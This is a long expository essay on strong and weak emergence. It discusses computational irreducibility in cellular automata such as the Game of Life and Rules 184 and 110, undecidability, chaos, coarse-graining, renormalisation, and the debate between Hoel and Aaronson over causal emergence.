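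Chance is the remaining possibility for strong emergence. Ellis insists that statistics are not enough, because we need to explain why particular events happen, such as the exact words in Rovelli's emails. If quantum chance affected those words, the earlier state of the particles would not have determined them. A higher level could help determine them only by changing the odds, and Rovelli asked whether Ellis meant that something beyond the usual probabilities selects quantum outcomes. Since Ellis agrees that context never alters the basic laws, it is hard to see how he could say yes. His examples support the claim that we need higher-level ideas to understand brains. They give much weaker support to the claim that physics leaves something undetermined for a higher level to determine.

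### What would count as evidence?

Rovelli's question suggests that if a whole adds something to its parts, some of them should behave differently in it than laws learned elsewhere predict, even after we account for everything acting on them. Kent (2020), in *Toy Models of Top Down Causation*, describes theories that would clearly break with reductionism. In one, different types of molecule would have different equations of motion, with no simpler principle from which they all followed. In another, living creatures would violate a conservation law that holds for everything else. Most physicists think such theories are unlikely, but the theories are coherent, and experiments could support them.

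Kent also builds a miniature world in which a whole does affect its parts. It is a row of cells, each containing a 0 or a 1, that a simple rule updates repeatedly. Patterns called gliders travel along the row and collide like particles. Kent then allows a random error to flip one cell at a particular moment. In one set of trials, he flipped each of 21 cells between two approaching gliders in turn. Six of these errors left the eventual outcome unchanged, and the other 15 changed which gliders came out of the collision.

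Next he adds a law about gliders, under which errors that would change the outcome never happen. To compensate, the other errors become more likely. Someone who had studied only rows without gliders would conclude that errors are equally likely in every cell. But in a row with two approaching gliders, she would find that errors never occurred in those 15 cells. She could not explain this from the cells and their neighbours, because whether an error is allowed depends on how it would affect the whole pattern.

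A comparable discovery about brains might be that a neuron fires differently while its owner is thinking about chess than it does in a laboratory dish, even when researchers reproduce in the dish every signal, chemical and electric field that reached it in the brain. Kent says there is no physical evidence that the known laws fail to describe how brains behave. That doesn't settle the question, because nobody can control everything that reaches a neuron in a living brain. But the laws have held wherever physicists could test them closely, which is a good reason to expect them to hold in brains too.

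Chalmers's argument, by contrast, doesn't require neurons to behave unusually. If consciousness accompanies the brain's activity without altering it, a complete record of every particle would look the same whether he was right or wrong. The emergentist Samuel Alexander held similar views in 1920. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, he allowed that a perfect calculator could predict where all matter would go but not the new qualities of living and thinking things.

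This position avoids conflict with physics, but Kent recalls an objection to it by the psychologist William James. If feelings have no effect on behaviour, it is an astonishing coincidence that pleasant ones tend to go with things that help us survive and painful ones with things that harm us. Evolution could not have arranged this, because creatures with the opposite feelings would have behaved the same way. A believer in strongly emergent consciousness therefore has to either accept the coincidence or predict that experience affects how particles move, which experiments could in principle detect.

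A failed derivation is much weaker evidence of strong emergence than a part that departs from the laws it follows elsewhere. Broad admitted that a law might only seem emergent because we don't know the fine structure or lack the mathematical skill to derive it, and within two years of his book the chemical bond began to look like an example of both problems. The derivation may also leave out some of the surroundings, as when someone tries to predict the rush hour without knowing when offices close, or it may use the wrong interaction rule. All of these problems are common in science, and we would have to exclude them before concluding that a property doesn't follow from its parts.

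Even when a part clearly departs from its predicted behaviour, the cause may not be strong emergence. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus was not moving as Newton's laws predicted from the known planets. The cause was another planet, Neptune, discovered in 1846. Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, and some astronomers looked for a hidden planet there too but never found one. Einstein's new theory of gravity, which applies to every planet, explained the discrepancy in 1915. To establish strong emergence, researchers would have to find a discrepancy that appeared only in wholes with a certain organisation, and then fail to explain it either by a missing component or by a better law that also held outside those wholes.

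## When is running the system the only way to predict it?

Deriving a wheel's rolling from its parts takes half a page, and a few lines of algebra show when evenly flowing traffic breaks down. Other derivations are much longer. For some properties, the only known way to find them is to run the system and watch, even though they follow entirely from the parts and are not strongly emergent. Weather forecasters do something similar when they compute the motion of the air a few minutes at a time. It is hard to tell whether a system has no shortcut or whether nobody has found one yet.

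### Bedau's definition

In *Weak Emergence* (1997), the philosopher Mark Bedau defined a large-scale state of a system as weakly emergent if it can be derived from the small-scale rules and the system's "external conditions", but only by simulation. The external conditions are how the parts started, what enters or leaves the system, and any chance events. To simulate the system, we apply the rules to every part to find its state a moment later, then repeat, so predicting twice as far ahead takes about twice as much computation.

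A wheel's rolling is weakly emergent in the sense used so far but not in Bedau's, because the formula for the wheel's acceleration gives its position after an hour as easily as after a second. In a later paper, *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, he calls such properties "resultant". Being a circle is another example. No single point has a shape, but if all the points lie at the same distance from a centre, they obviously form a circle.

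Running the system is the only way to predict a property if no shorter derivation exists, including one that nobody has found yet. Bedau imagines a "Laplacian supercalculator" that makes no mistakes and works far faster than any human, but it would still have to go through the steps. If someone later found a shortcut, that would show the property had never been weakly emergent.

*Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports an objection by Jessica Wilson and others that a definition based on derivation can only describe what people know. But whether a number is prime depends on which multiplications produce it, not on whether anyone has checked. Bedau's definition seems objective in the same way, though it is difficult to find out what it applies to.

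### The Game of Life

Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in the 1960s. It takes place on an endless grid of square cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive.

Some patterns are easy to predict. In a two-by-two block, each cell has three living neighbours, so the block never changes. A row of three turns into a column of three and back again. A five-cell pattern called a glider reappears every four steps, one square further along the diagonal.

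The R pentomino also has only five cells, but it spreads out irregularly and throws off gliders. Will the number of living cells grow forever? As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out is to run it. After 1,103 steps it settles into a collection of small patterns that stay as they are or repeat. (The gliders that escaped keep travelling, but each still has five cells.)

Even here, simulation alone cannot show that the growth has ended. It gives the pattern at step 1,103, but nobody can simulate all the steps after that. We know the growth has ended because we can prove that blocks never change and that departing gliders meet nothing. Bedau could fairly reply that nobody could have begun this proof without first running the pattern.

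Bedau admits he knows of no proof that simulation is the only way to settle the question, but thinks the empirical evidence is good enough. The evidence is mainly that nobody has found a shortcut, which calls for caution because people do sometimes find one. In 1984 the programmer Bill Gosper published a method, now called Hashlife, that stores what happened to patches of the grid and reuses the results. For patterns with a lot of repetition, it can skip billions of steps and still give the exact result. Bedau's definition leaves it unclear whether this counts as simulation.

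A single pattern is also a poor test of whether running the system is the only way to predict it, because once somebody has run the R pentomino, anyone else can look up the result. A better test is whether one method could predict the result for every starting pattern with much less work than running it. Two simpler systems show that whether such a method exists depends heavily on the rule.

### Rule 184, where there is a shortcut

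The Game of Life is a *cellular automaton*, a set of cells that all update at once by the same rule, each responding only to cells nearby. The simplest kind is a single row of 0s and 1s in which each cell responds to itself and its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight combinations, from 111 down to 000. A rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each combination, so there are 256 possible rules. *Cellular Automata Models of Road Traffic* describes one whose results, written in that order, are 10111000, the binary form of 184.

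Rule 184 is a very crude model of traffic. A 1 is a car and a 0 is an empty space. A car moves one cell to the right if that cell is empty and otherwise waits. Unlike the drivers in more realistic models, these have no reaction time and only one speed. Here are six cars on a ring of ten cells, where the last cell leads back to the first:

| Step | Ring | Cars about to move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1111110000 | 1 |
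| 1 | 1111101000 | 2 |
| 2 | 1111010100 | 3 |
| 3 | 1110101010 | 4 |
| 4 | 1101010101 | 4 |
| 5 | 1010101011 | 4 |

From step 3 onwards, four cars move and two wait at each step. The waiting cars form a small jam that moves backwards, as real jams do, by one cell per step.

We could have predicted this without running anything, by counting the places where two cars are next to each other and the places where two empty cells are. At the start there are five pairs of cars and three pairs of empty cells. Under Rule 184, pairs of cars drift backwards, pairs of empty cells drift forwards, and when a pair of cars meets a pair of empty cells, both disappear. The three pairs of empty cells therefore vanish, along with three of the five pairs of cars. After that, every empty cell has a car directly behind it, which moves in at the next step, so four cars move at each step, one for each of the four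 empty cells.

If there are more empty cells than cars, the pairs of cars vanish instead, and every car moves at every step. So the long-run flow, in cars moving per cell at each step, is

flow = the smaller of density and (1 − density)

where density is the fraction of cells with a car in them. For the six cars it is 0.4. *Generalized Deterministic Traffic Rules* gives the same result in terms of speed. Above a density of one half, the average speed is (1 − density)/density, and multiplying by the density gives the flow.

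Fukś extends the result in *Exact results for deterministic cellular automata traffic models*, which derives the flow at any time, including before the traffic has settled. Kujala and Lukka extend it to a wider family of rules in *Exact limiting solutions for certain deterministic traffic rules*, which gives an efficient method for finding the exact final flow from a particular starting arrangement.

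On this ring, even the position of every car is easy to predict. From step 3 on, the whole pattern moves back one cell at each step, so at step 1,003 it looks exactly as it did at step 3. Since no simulation is necessary, Bedau would not call the jam weakly emergent.

### Rule 110 and the halting problem

Rule 110 looks no more complicated. Cook (2009) describes it in one sentence in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*: a 0 becomes a 1 if the cell to its right is a 1, and a 1 becomes a 0 if both its neighbors are 1s. Starting from a single 1 among endless 0s, the first few rows are 1, 11, 111, 1101, 11111 and 110001. Many steps later, structures appear that travel across a regular background and collide.

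The physicist Stephen Wolfram conjectured in 1985 that Rule 110 could carry out any computation. Matthew Cook developed a proof while working as his assistant and published it in 2004 as *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata*. Cook showed that the colliding structures can imitate a simple kind of computer called a cyclic tag system. This computer has a string of symbols and a list of words that it cycles through in order. At each step it deletes the first symbol of the string and, if that symbol was a 1, adds the current word to the end. Some cyclic tag systems can run any program, so Rule 110 can too. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) fills in details of the proof, such as how to decode the result from the row.

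Universality matters for prediction because Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose such a checker existed. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of the result. If the checker answered "stops", the program would run forever, and if it answered "runs forever", the program would stop, so the checker would be wrong either way.

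A program can be translated into a starting row for Rule 110 so that a particular pattern appears if and only if the program stops. A general method for predicting whether the pattern will appear would therefore also determine whether any given program stops, which Turing proved no method can do. This makes the question *undecidable*, meaning that no single method answers every case correctly. The same holds for the Game of Life, where Conway proved that streams of gliders can act as the signals in a computer. Bedau concludes that no algorithm can determine, for every Life pattern, whether it will ever settle down.

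This result is about all patterns taken together, so we can still know the futures of some patterns, such as the R pentomino. We can also find the state of a cell after a million steps by running the rule for a million steps.

Undecidability also requires unlimited space. Cook's construction uses a row whose repeating patterns continue endlessly in both directions, and according to Esolang's *Rule 110*, nobody knows whether the rule is universal when the starting pattern is finite. On a ring of ten cells, Rule 110 has only 1,024 possible states, so it must start repeating within 1,024 steps, and running it that long answers every question about its future. But a ring of 300 cells has about 10⁹⁰ states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so running it until it repeats may take too long to be useful.

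Because of undecidability, sometimes even simulation isn't enough, and Bedau's usual definition doesn't cover these cases. If a pattern is never going to appear, running the row will not reveal this, however long we wait. In a later paper, Bedau allows for a stronger kind of emergence in which the necessary simulation is infinite. This is still not strong emergence, because the row follows no law beyond the rule itself.

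### What is proved about irreducibility?

Wolfram calls a system *computationally irreducible* if no method of predicting it takes much less computing than running it step by step. To know its state after a million steps, we have to run all million or do an equivalent amount of computing. He believes that such systems are common in nature and that this is why scientists have found complex systems so hard to model.

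The phrase "much shorter" is necessary because some savings are always possible. For example, we can compute in advance what Rule 110 does to every possible block of cells over several steps and store the results in a table. Each look-up then replaces several steps, but predicting twice as far ahead still takes about twice as many look-ups.

Rule 110 is universal, so some questions about its unlimited future are undecidable. Cook also reports that Turlough Neary and Damien Woods found a much faster way for it to imitate other computers than his original construction. Given this faster method, a formula for Rule 110 as quick as the one for Rule 184, and valid for every starting row, would let us get the results of very long computations almost at once. Computer scientists have proved that some long computations can't be shortened that much, so no such formula exists.

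That is still weaker than what Wolfram means by irreducibility, because it doesn't show that predicting a million steps always takes about a million steps' worth of work. Some starting rows have shortcuts, such as a row of 0s, which never changes.

For most other automata, irreducibility is a conjecture based on computer experiments. Wolfram sorted automata into four classes. Those in the first settle into a steady state, and those in the second settle into simple repeating or nested patterns. Those in the third look random, and those in the fourth, which includes Rule 110, produce structures that move and interact. In *Universality and Complexity in Cellular Automata*, Wolfram (1984) wrote that automata in the fourth class were "probably" capable of universal computation. He also proposed that most automata in the last two classes are irreducible. He became more confident after the proof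 for Rule 110, and Wolfram Science, the website for his book *A New Kind of Science*, says that the threshold for universality now seems "remarkably easy to reach".

He may be right about automata, but extending the claim to nature requires further argument. Rule 110 works as a computer only when somebody carefully prepares its starting row. Even if cars could in theory form a computer, nothing suggests that they do so in ordinary traffic.

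### Predicting blocks instead of cells

People seldom need to know the state of every cell. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld asked whether automata that seem irreducible become predictable when we settle for less detail. They divided the row into blocks, replaced each block with a single symbol, which discarded some of the information, and looked for a rule that would predict the symbols without the discarded details. They accepted a rule only if it was right for every possible starting row.

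This is a form of coarse-graining, and it worked for 240 of the 256 rules. The researchers don't know whether it failed on the other 16 for some deep reason or because their computers could test only small blocks.

Under Rule 146, for example, a cell becomes 1 if the three cells it depends on are 001, 100 or 111, and the resulting pattern looks random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells in threes and recorded only whether each block was full, meaning all three cells were 1s. The blocks follow Rule 128, under which a block is full only if it and both its neighbours were full at the previous step.

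We can see why by checking the combinations. Under Rule 146, three 1s in a row can come only from five 1s in a row. A long run of 1s therefore loses a cell at each end at every step, and no new run of three forms. After three steps, a block is full only if it and the blocks on either side were full before. So we can predict exactly how long a run of 1s will last without knowing anything about the disorder around it.

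Once the long runs have disappeared, the coarse description correctly predicts that there will never be another full block, but it does not predict the individual cells, which may go on looking random.

Rule 110 is a more extreme example. It can never produce the sequence 01010, so that sequence can appear only in the starting row. If we record only whether each block of five cells contains it, the future is easy to predict, because the answer is no for every later row. *Prediction* (2010) says that Rule 110 becomes "relatively simple and predictable" in the right coarse-grained view, but that description is too generous because the forecast tells us so little.

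Israeli and Goldenfeld call this example trivial, and they report a better one in a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*. Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik had designed an automaton with 14 possible states per cell that can simulate any other automaton. Their design left some entries in the rule table open, and Israeli and Goldenfeld filled these with an instruction to leave the cell unchanged. They then grouped the cells in pairs and kept only four symbols, which gave a description in which nothing ever changes. This description correctly predicts where three kinds of lasting structure will be, but it misses everything more complicated.

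They also coarse-grained Rule 184 by recording only how many cars each pair of cells held. This discards the cars' exact positions but keeps the density of traffic, and it still shows where the jams are and how they move.

These results show that an irreducible system can still be predictable at some level of detail, but not that a useful coarse description always exists. Israeli and Goldenfeld found evidence that almost every automaton has some coarse description if the blocks are large enough, but part of that evidence includes trivial cases like the one for Rule 110. For each system, researchers have to check whether the predictable features are of any interest.

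### Statistical laws in systems we have to run

Forecasts can also be statistical. Bedau points out that the only way to tell whether a particular random Life pattern will soon produce a glider is usually to run it. But running many random patterns shows how often gliders appear, and that frequency gives a good estimate for the next pattern.

Changing the rule slightly can make such forecasts much easier. In what Bedau calls 3-3 Life, a cell is alive at the next step only if exactly three neighbours are alive now. Every starting pattern he describes quickly shrinks to a few small fixed or repeating patterns. In 2-2 Life, which requires exactly two living neighbours, nearly every pattern spreads as a disorderly mass of living and dead cells. We can be confident about the general outcome in both cases, but we have to run the system to learn the exact arrangement. The original Game of Life is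 harder to predict because it has no typical outcome, and changing one cell can change everything that follows.

Bedau gives a more lifelike example from a computer model by Norman Packard, in which simple creatures search for food and reproduce with mutations. Bedau and his colleagues suspected that evolution would adjust the mutation rate to balance keeping useful behaviour against trying new behaviour. To test this, they scrambled the genes of every creature at step 333,333, so that nothing inherited was worth keeping. The average mutation rate rose sharply, then fell again once the population had recovered. They had predicted this without knowing what any individual creature would do.

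### The spectral gap

Coarse descriptions don't always avoid undecidability. In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved that there is no general method for deciding whether a material has a *spectral gap*, a minimum energy needed to lift the material out of its lowest energy state. Materials with a gap behave very differently at low temperatures from those without one, so physicists would like to calculate the gap from the forces between the particles.

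The proof describes imaginary materials, each a flat grid of quantum particles. The forces between neighbouring particles encode a computer program, and whether there is a gap depends on whether the program ever stops. A method that could tell, for every such material, whether it has a gap would therefore solve the halting problem. The particles are very unlike those in ordinary materials, and the proof doesn't rule out finding the gap in particular cases.

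The theorem also applies only to infinitely large grids. Any finite piece of material has a lowest and a next-lowest energy, which a large enough computer could calculate to any accuracy. Physicists usually study larger and larger pieces and assume that the trend continues, but the theorem shows that it may not. A material might seem to have no gap at every size anyone could calculate and then develop one at a much larger size, and there is no general way to predict where that will happen.

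### Chaos

In all these examples the starting state is known exactly. When it isn't, chaos makes prediction hard because small errors in the starting state grow, and this would be true even if every system had a shortcut. For example, we can start with a number between 0 and 1, such as 0.73146…, and repeatedly multiply it by ten and drop the whole number in front. The first step leaves 0.3146…. Each step deletes the first decimal, so we can find the result after a million steps by deleting the first million decimals. But if we have measured the starting number to only six decimals, we know nothing about where it will be after six steps.

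In a chaotic system, small errors grow roughly exponentially, until they are as large as the system allows. If the error at the start is e₀ and it grows at a rate L, then after a time t it is about

error = e₀ × exp(Lt)

A forecast becomes useless when the error reaches the largest size we can tolerate. Solving for the time gives

forecast time = (1/L) × ln(largest tolerable error / e₀)

If we make the first measurement a thousand times more accurate, the forecast time increases by ln(1,000)/L, or about 6.9/L. In the example with decimals, L is ln(10), or about 2.3 per step, so the improvement adds three steps, one for each extra decimal. The gain is the same however accurate the measurement was to begin with.

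*Prediction* notes that the path of each of the roughly 10²⁵ air molecules in an office becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. A molecule travels nearly two hundred times its own width between collisions, so a small error in where two molecules meet becomes a few hundred times larger by the next collision. Measuring a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by little more than one collision, or less than a billionth of a second. Yet the air pressure in the office is easy to predict, because it depends on averages over a huge number of molecules.

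Chaos and irreducibility can therefore occur separately. The number that loses its decimals is chaotic but has an exact shortcut, while Rule 110 is hard to predict even when we know every cell in the starting row. The weather is chaotic like the number, but nobody has found a way to forecast it in detail without simulation.

### Which predictions does each obstacle block?

Many predictions fail for the simpler reason that nobody has the necessary facts. Bedau notes that to predict an open system exactly, we would have to know in advance everything that will enter it. A missing fact can also spoil a statistical forecast if it affects everyone at once, as when a traffic forecaster doesn't know that Friday is a public holiday.

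| Obstacle | Does it block exact prediction? | Does it block statistical forecasts too? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing data | In practice. A reasoner with full information would have the facts. | Only if the missing facts change the averages, as a public holiday does. |
| Chaos | In practice, beyond a certain time. Perfect measurements would remove the problem. | Usually not. Air pressure is predictable although the paths of the molecules are not. |
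| Computing cost, including irreducibility | In practice. With unlimited computing we could run the system for as many steps as we liked. | Often not, because a sample of runs may be enough. Rare outcomes and systems with no typical behaviour are harder. |
| Undecidability | In principle, but only for a method that must cover every case in a system with unlimited space or time. | Sometimes. The spectral gap is itself a property of the whole material, so averaging over its particles doesn't help. |

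## Can a description of the whole predict better than a description of the parts?

Israeli and Goldenfeld could forecast some blocks of cells without following every cell, and anyone can measure the air pressure in an office without tracking its molecules. People draw conclusions of different strength from successes like these. The weakest is that a description of the whole needs less data or less computing than a description of the parts. A stronger one is that it is more informative, which has a definite meaning only once someone has chosen a measure of information. The strongest is that it contains facts the parts do not determine, which would be strong emergence. An argument for one of these claims can easily be mistaken for an argument for another.

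### Anderson on reconstructing the world from its laws

In *More Is Different* (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson separated two ideas that he thought his colleagues had confused. He fully accepted reductionism, the view that everything obeys the same fundamental laws. He denied that it implies what he called the "constructionist" view, that someone who has those laws can work out the rest of the world from them. Chemistry obeys the laws of particle physics, and psychology obeys those of biology, but he thought each science needs new concepts that take as much inspiration to find as those of the science below it. His best historical evidence was superconductivity, in which a cold metal carries current without resistance. Physicists had every law they needed to explain it for 30 years before anyone did.

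Anderson's theoretical argument is about *broken symmetry*, and his simplest example starts with ammonia. The molecule is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the tip and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The laws that govern it are the same for left and right, so the pyramid and its mirror image have the same energy. Over time the molecule is in each form equally often, because the nitrogen slips through the triangle of hydrogens and turns the pyramid inside out about 30 billion times a second. A similar molecule with phosphorus in place of nitrogen is twice as heavy and flips a tenth as often. If fluorine then replaces the hydrogen, the molecule flips too slowly for anyone to have observed it. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, never flips, so a left-handed one stays left-handed even though the laws that govern it are still symmetrical.

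Living things make sugar with only one handedness, and symmetrical laws can't determine which. Predicting it would also require knowing how things started, just as the race between the hoop and the disc depended on where the molecules were. Anderson doesn't dwell on this, but it is part of the reason nobody can rebuild the world from its laws alone.

Anderson's other reason is that many large-scale ideas are exact only for infinitely many particles. A few particles whirling around each other have no definite shape, and a change such as freezing is perfectly sharp only in an infinite system. He wrote that to derive such behaviour from the fundamental laws, we would have to solve a problem with infinitely many bodies and then apply the answer to a finite system. This is a serious obstacle for physicists, but real crystals are finite, so a reasoner with unlimited computing power could calculate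 their behaviour directly. It would find that freezing is very abrupt but not perfectly sharp.

Anderson's argument is therefore about what people can work out. The abstract of *Fifty years of ‘More is different’* (2022) summarizes it as the claim that we can't infer chemistry from our knowledge of physics. That is fair if it means that chemists have to study chemistry directly. It would be misleading as a claim about what the laws of physics imply, since superconductivity turned out to follow from laws that physicists already had.

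### Why most details drop out

Describing a whole system takes new concepts, but surprisingly few. A fluid has an enormous number of molecules, yet engineers describe it with a handful of quantities. Even more surprisingly, systems made of quite different parts often follow the same large-scale law. Physicists call this *universality*.

The simplest case is a walker who takes random steps along a line. Suppose one walker tosses a coin for each step and another rolls a die, so their single steps look very different, but both have an average step of zero and the same spread. Now suppose we add the steps in pairs and divide each sum by √2, which keeps the spread the same. Each time we do this, any lopsidedness in the steps shrinks by a factor of √2, and any excess of very long steps shrinks by a factor of 2. After ten rounds, each combined step contains 1,024 of the original ones, the lopsidedness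 is 1/32 of what it was and the excess of long steps is about 1/1,000. Because only the spread is unchanged, both walkers' positions end up following the same bell curve, and the curve can't be used to tell which walker tossed the coin.

*Renormalisation*, which the physicist Kenneth Wilson developed in the early 1970s, applies the same procedure to parts that interact. Physicists replace each block of neighbouring parts with a single average, rescale, work out the rule that the blocks follow, and repeat. Most details of the original rule fade with each round, but a few persist or grow. Two systems that differ only in the details that fade will behave alike on a large scale.

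If we heat water and steam together under enough pressure, their densities converge until they are equal at about 374 °C. Certain magnets lose their magnetism in the same way at their own critical temperature. Close to that temperature, the difference in density and the strength of the magnet both shrink in proportion to the temperature gap raised to the power of about 0.33, so they fall by about a fifth each time the gap halves. A water molecule has little in common with an atom in a magnet, but both systems are three-dimensional, their parts affect mainly their neighbours, and their large-scale state comes in two opposite kinds (dense or thin for water, up or down for magnets). These shared features are among the few that still affect how the whole behaves near the critical temperature.

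The details still matter despite universality. The power is the same for water and the magnet, but the temperature at which each changes depends on the forces between its parts, and someone has to measure or calculate it. Similarly, the density at which traffic starts to jam depends on how people drive.

### Large-scale processes that predict themselves

Sometimes a forecast loses nothing by ignoring the parts. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) gives an exact test for this. It compares two forecasters who want to predict the future of some large-scale quantity. One knows only the quantity's past, and the other knows the past of every part. If the second forecaster does no better, the quantity is *informationally closed*. The title compares such quantities to computer programs. When a program adds two numbers, the result depends on the numbers and not on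 what individual electrons in the machine are doing.

They apply the test to a simple model of a gas in two connected chambers. At each step, chance picks one of n molecules, which moves to the other chamber with probability q and otherwise stays. If z molecules are in the left chamber, then

chance that z falls by one = q z / n

chance that z rises by one = q (n − z) / n

With 40 molecules, 30 of them on the left, and q equal to a half, z falls with probability 37.5 per cent, rises with probability 12.5 per cent and otherwise stays the same. These probabilities are the same whichever 30 molecules are on the left. Forty labelled molecules can be placed in two chambers in about a trillion ways, but z has only 41 possible values, so a forecaster can avoid nearly all the work by following only z, without losing accuracy.

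Whether z alone is enough to make the forecast depends on the rule for how the molecules move. If ten of the molecules were sticky and moved only half as often, the forecaster would also need to know how many of those ten were on the left.

Rosas and colleagues also find closure in more complicated models. In a simulation of refugees moving between camps, the current number of people in each camp is, under certain conditions, enough to predict the future numbers, so the computation needed depends mainly on the number of camps instead of the number of people. Another example is the Hopfield network, a model of memory in which artificial neurons switch each other on and off. The network stores patterns, and each neuron's next state depends on the others only through how closely the whole network currently resembles each stored pattern. For a network of 1,000 neurons with five patterns, five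 numbers are therefore enough to predict what the network will do next, instead of 1,000.

These results are the best support for the claim that forecasting from a large-scale description takes less work, because they prove that the forecast is just as good. But closure means only that knowing the parts gives a forecaster no advantage. It can't put her at a disadvantage, because she can always count the molecules on the left herself.

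In practice, she may not know all the parts. Suppose she has tracked 20 of the 40 molecules and found 15 of them on the left. The total on the left could then be anything from 15 to 35, and someone with a single reading of that total would predict better. Real choices between levels of description are usually like this, which is why a pressure gauge is more useful for prediction than an incomplete list of molecules.

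Pure noise passes the closure test because nothing about the parts helps to predict noise. Rosas and colleagues therefore also analyze what each level computes. They admit that the theory is difficult to apply to data from large systems.

### Effective information

Some researchers believe that a description of the whole can predict better than a description of the parts. In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel (2025) traces the best-known version of this idea to a paper he published in 2013 with Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi, who with him called it *causal emergence*. Causal emergence rests on a measure of how strongly a system's present state controls its next one. Gazzaniga, who used the traffic analogy, edited the 2013 paper for the journal.

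To calculate this measure, *effective information*, we imagine setting the system to each of its possible states equally often and seeing what happens next. Uncertainty is measured in bits. A choice between n equally likely outcomes has log₂(n) bits of uncertainty, so a coin toss has one bit and an eight-sided die has three. Then

effective information = uncertainty about the next state − average uncertainty that remains once we know which state we set

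Consider a system with eight states. From any of states 1 to 7, it moves at random to one of those seven, possibly the same one. From state 8 it never moves. If we set all eight states equally often, each also turns up equally often at the next step, which gives 3 bits of uncertainty. Knowing that we set one of the first seven leaves log₂(7), or 2.81 bits. Knowing that we set state 8 leaves none. The average is 7/8 × 2.81, or 2.46 bits, so

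effective information of the eight states = 3 − 2.46 = 0.54 bits

We can group states 1 to 7 as A and call state 8 B. A always leads to A, and B always leads to B. If we set A and B equally often, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about what comes next, and knowing which one we set removes all of it, so the effective information is 1 bit. This is 0.46 bits more than for the eight-state description, a gain that Hoel and his colleagues called causal emergence.

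The gain comes from a change in how the experimenter sets the system's state, not from better forecasts. If the system is in state 3, someone who knows this and someone who knows only that it is in A will both forecast that each of the first seven states is equally likely next. An experimenter who chooses the state with an eight-sided die will pick one of the first seven states seven times out of eight, and those settings all have the same effect. One who tosses a coin between A and B gets a different effect for each setting. The gain measures how much more clearly the outcome reflects the setting in the coin-toss experiment.

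Suppose instead that states 1 to 7 always lead to state 1, while state 8 stays put. The current state then predicts the next one perfectly, but the effective information of the eight states is still only 0.54 bits, because seven of them lead to the same state. Hoel calls this convergence *degeneracy*, and he calls the reliability with which a state leads to its successor *determinism*. Effective information falls when noise reduces determinism or convergence raises degeneracy, and grouping states can correct either problem.

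### Aaronson's objection

The variation comes from a 2017 blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*. He argued that the gain comes only from normalisation. The calculation weights the eight states equally at the small scale and the two groups equally at the large scale. These are different assumptions, because if all eight states are equally likely, A is seven times as likely as B. He thought a fair comparison should use the same assumption at both levels.

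For the eight-state example, both choices are easy to work out:

| How we choose the starting state | Information from the exact state | Information from the group |
|---|---|---|
| All eight states equally often, so A comes up 7 times in 8 | 0.54 bits | 0.54 bits |
| A and B equally often, so state 8 comes up half the time | 1 bit | 1 bit |

There is no gain within any row. Causal emergence appears only when we compare the 0.54 in the top row with the 1 in the bottom row. No other example could do better, because summarising data never adds information, by a general theorem called the *data processing inequality*. As Aaronson put it, you can compute the group from the exact state, but not the exact state from the group.

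Another criticism, according to *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026), is that the original theory chose the grouping with the most effective information even if the grouped model misrepresented the system. For example, suppose states 7 and 8 are grouped together. If the system is equally likely to start in either state, it has a 57 per cent chance of still being in the group one step later. If it is still there, it is probably in state 8, so its chance of staying for another step is 89 per cent. A model that gives the group one fixed chance of staying would therefore be wrong. The paper reports that later researchers have added an accuracy requirement.

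### Hoel's replies and the 2025 revision

Hoel had anticipated part of Aaronson's objection in a 2017 paper that Aaronson quotes. Hoel wrote that the experimenter's choice of settings only reveals a causal structure that already exists, and that nature might supply inputs spread evenly over the groups. Aaronson answered that nature might equally supply many other inputs. He stood by his view after Hoel sent him a five-page response.

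In 2025 Hoel added a better argument. To find out whether a switch controls a light bulb, we flip it up and down. We don't weight each position by the number of ways its atoms could be arranged, and it would be absurd to make engineers do so. This is a good defence of testing a switch by its positions, but it doesn't justify the comparison between levels. Someone who describes the switch atom by atom could also choose the atoms' states so that the switch is up half the time, as in the bottom row of the table, and would then predict the bulb just as well.

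He also insists that prediction and causation are different. A complete description of the particles in a room would predict what a thermostat shows. But a reading of 20 °C requires the room to be at that temperature, not any exact arrangement of its particles, since countless arrangements would produce the same reading. This argument resembles the interventionist defence of higher-level causes and is reasonable for the same reason. But a preference for causes without superfluous detail doesn't depend on effective information.

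The 2025 revision replaces effective information with a score built from the *sufficiency* of causes (how likely a cause is to produce its effect) and their *necessity* (how likely the effect is not to happen without the cause). In the version that uses determinism and degeneracy, the score is effective information divided by log₂ of the number of states, so it ranges from 0 to 1. The eight states score 0.54/3, or 0.18, and the two groups score 1.

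Hoel says that the new score can rise even when the weights at the large scale come directly from those at the small scale, as Aaronson demanded. The eight-state example supports this: with all eight states equally likely, the score still rises from 0.18 to 0.54. But the information is 0.54 bits at both levels, and the score rises only because we divide the information by 3 for eight states and by 1 for two groups. The rise shows that the eight-state description includes many distinctions that don't affect what happens next. This is closer to saying that the coarse description is economical than that it holds more information.

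One of Hoel's examples supports this reading. It has eight states in two groups of four, and each state moves at random within its group. The effective information is 1 bit at either level, so there is no causal emergence under the 2013 theory. Hoel presents this as a failure that the new score corrects, since the score rises from 1/3 for the states to 1 for the groups. Aaronson's objection explains the 2013 result, because when groups are the same size, weighting the states equally also weights the groups equally, and describing the system by groups doesn't increase the effective information.

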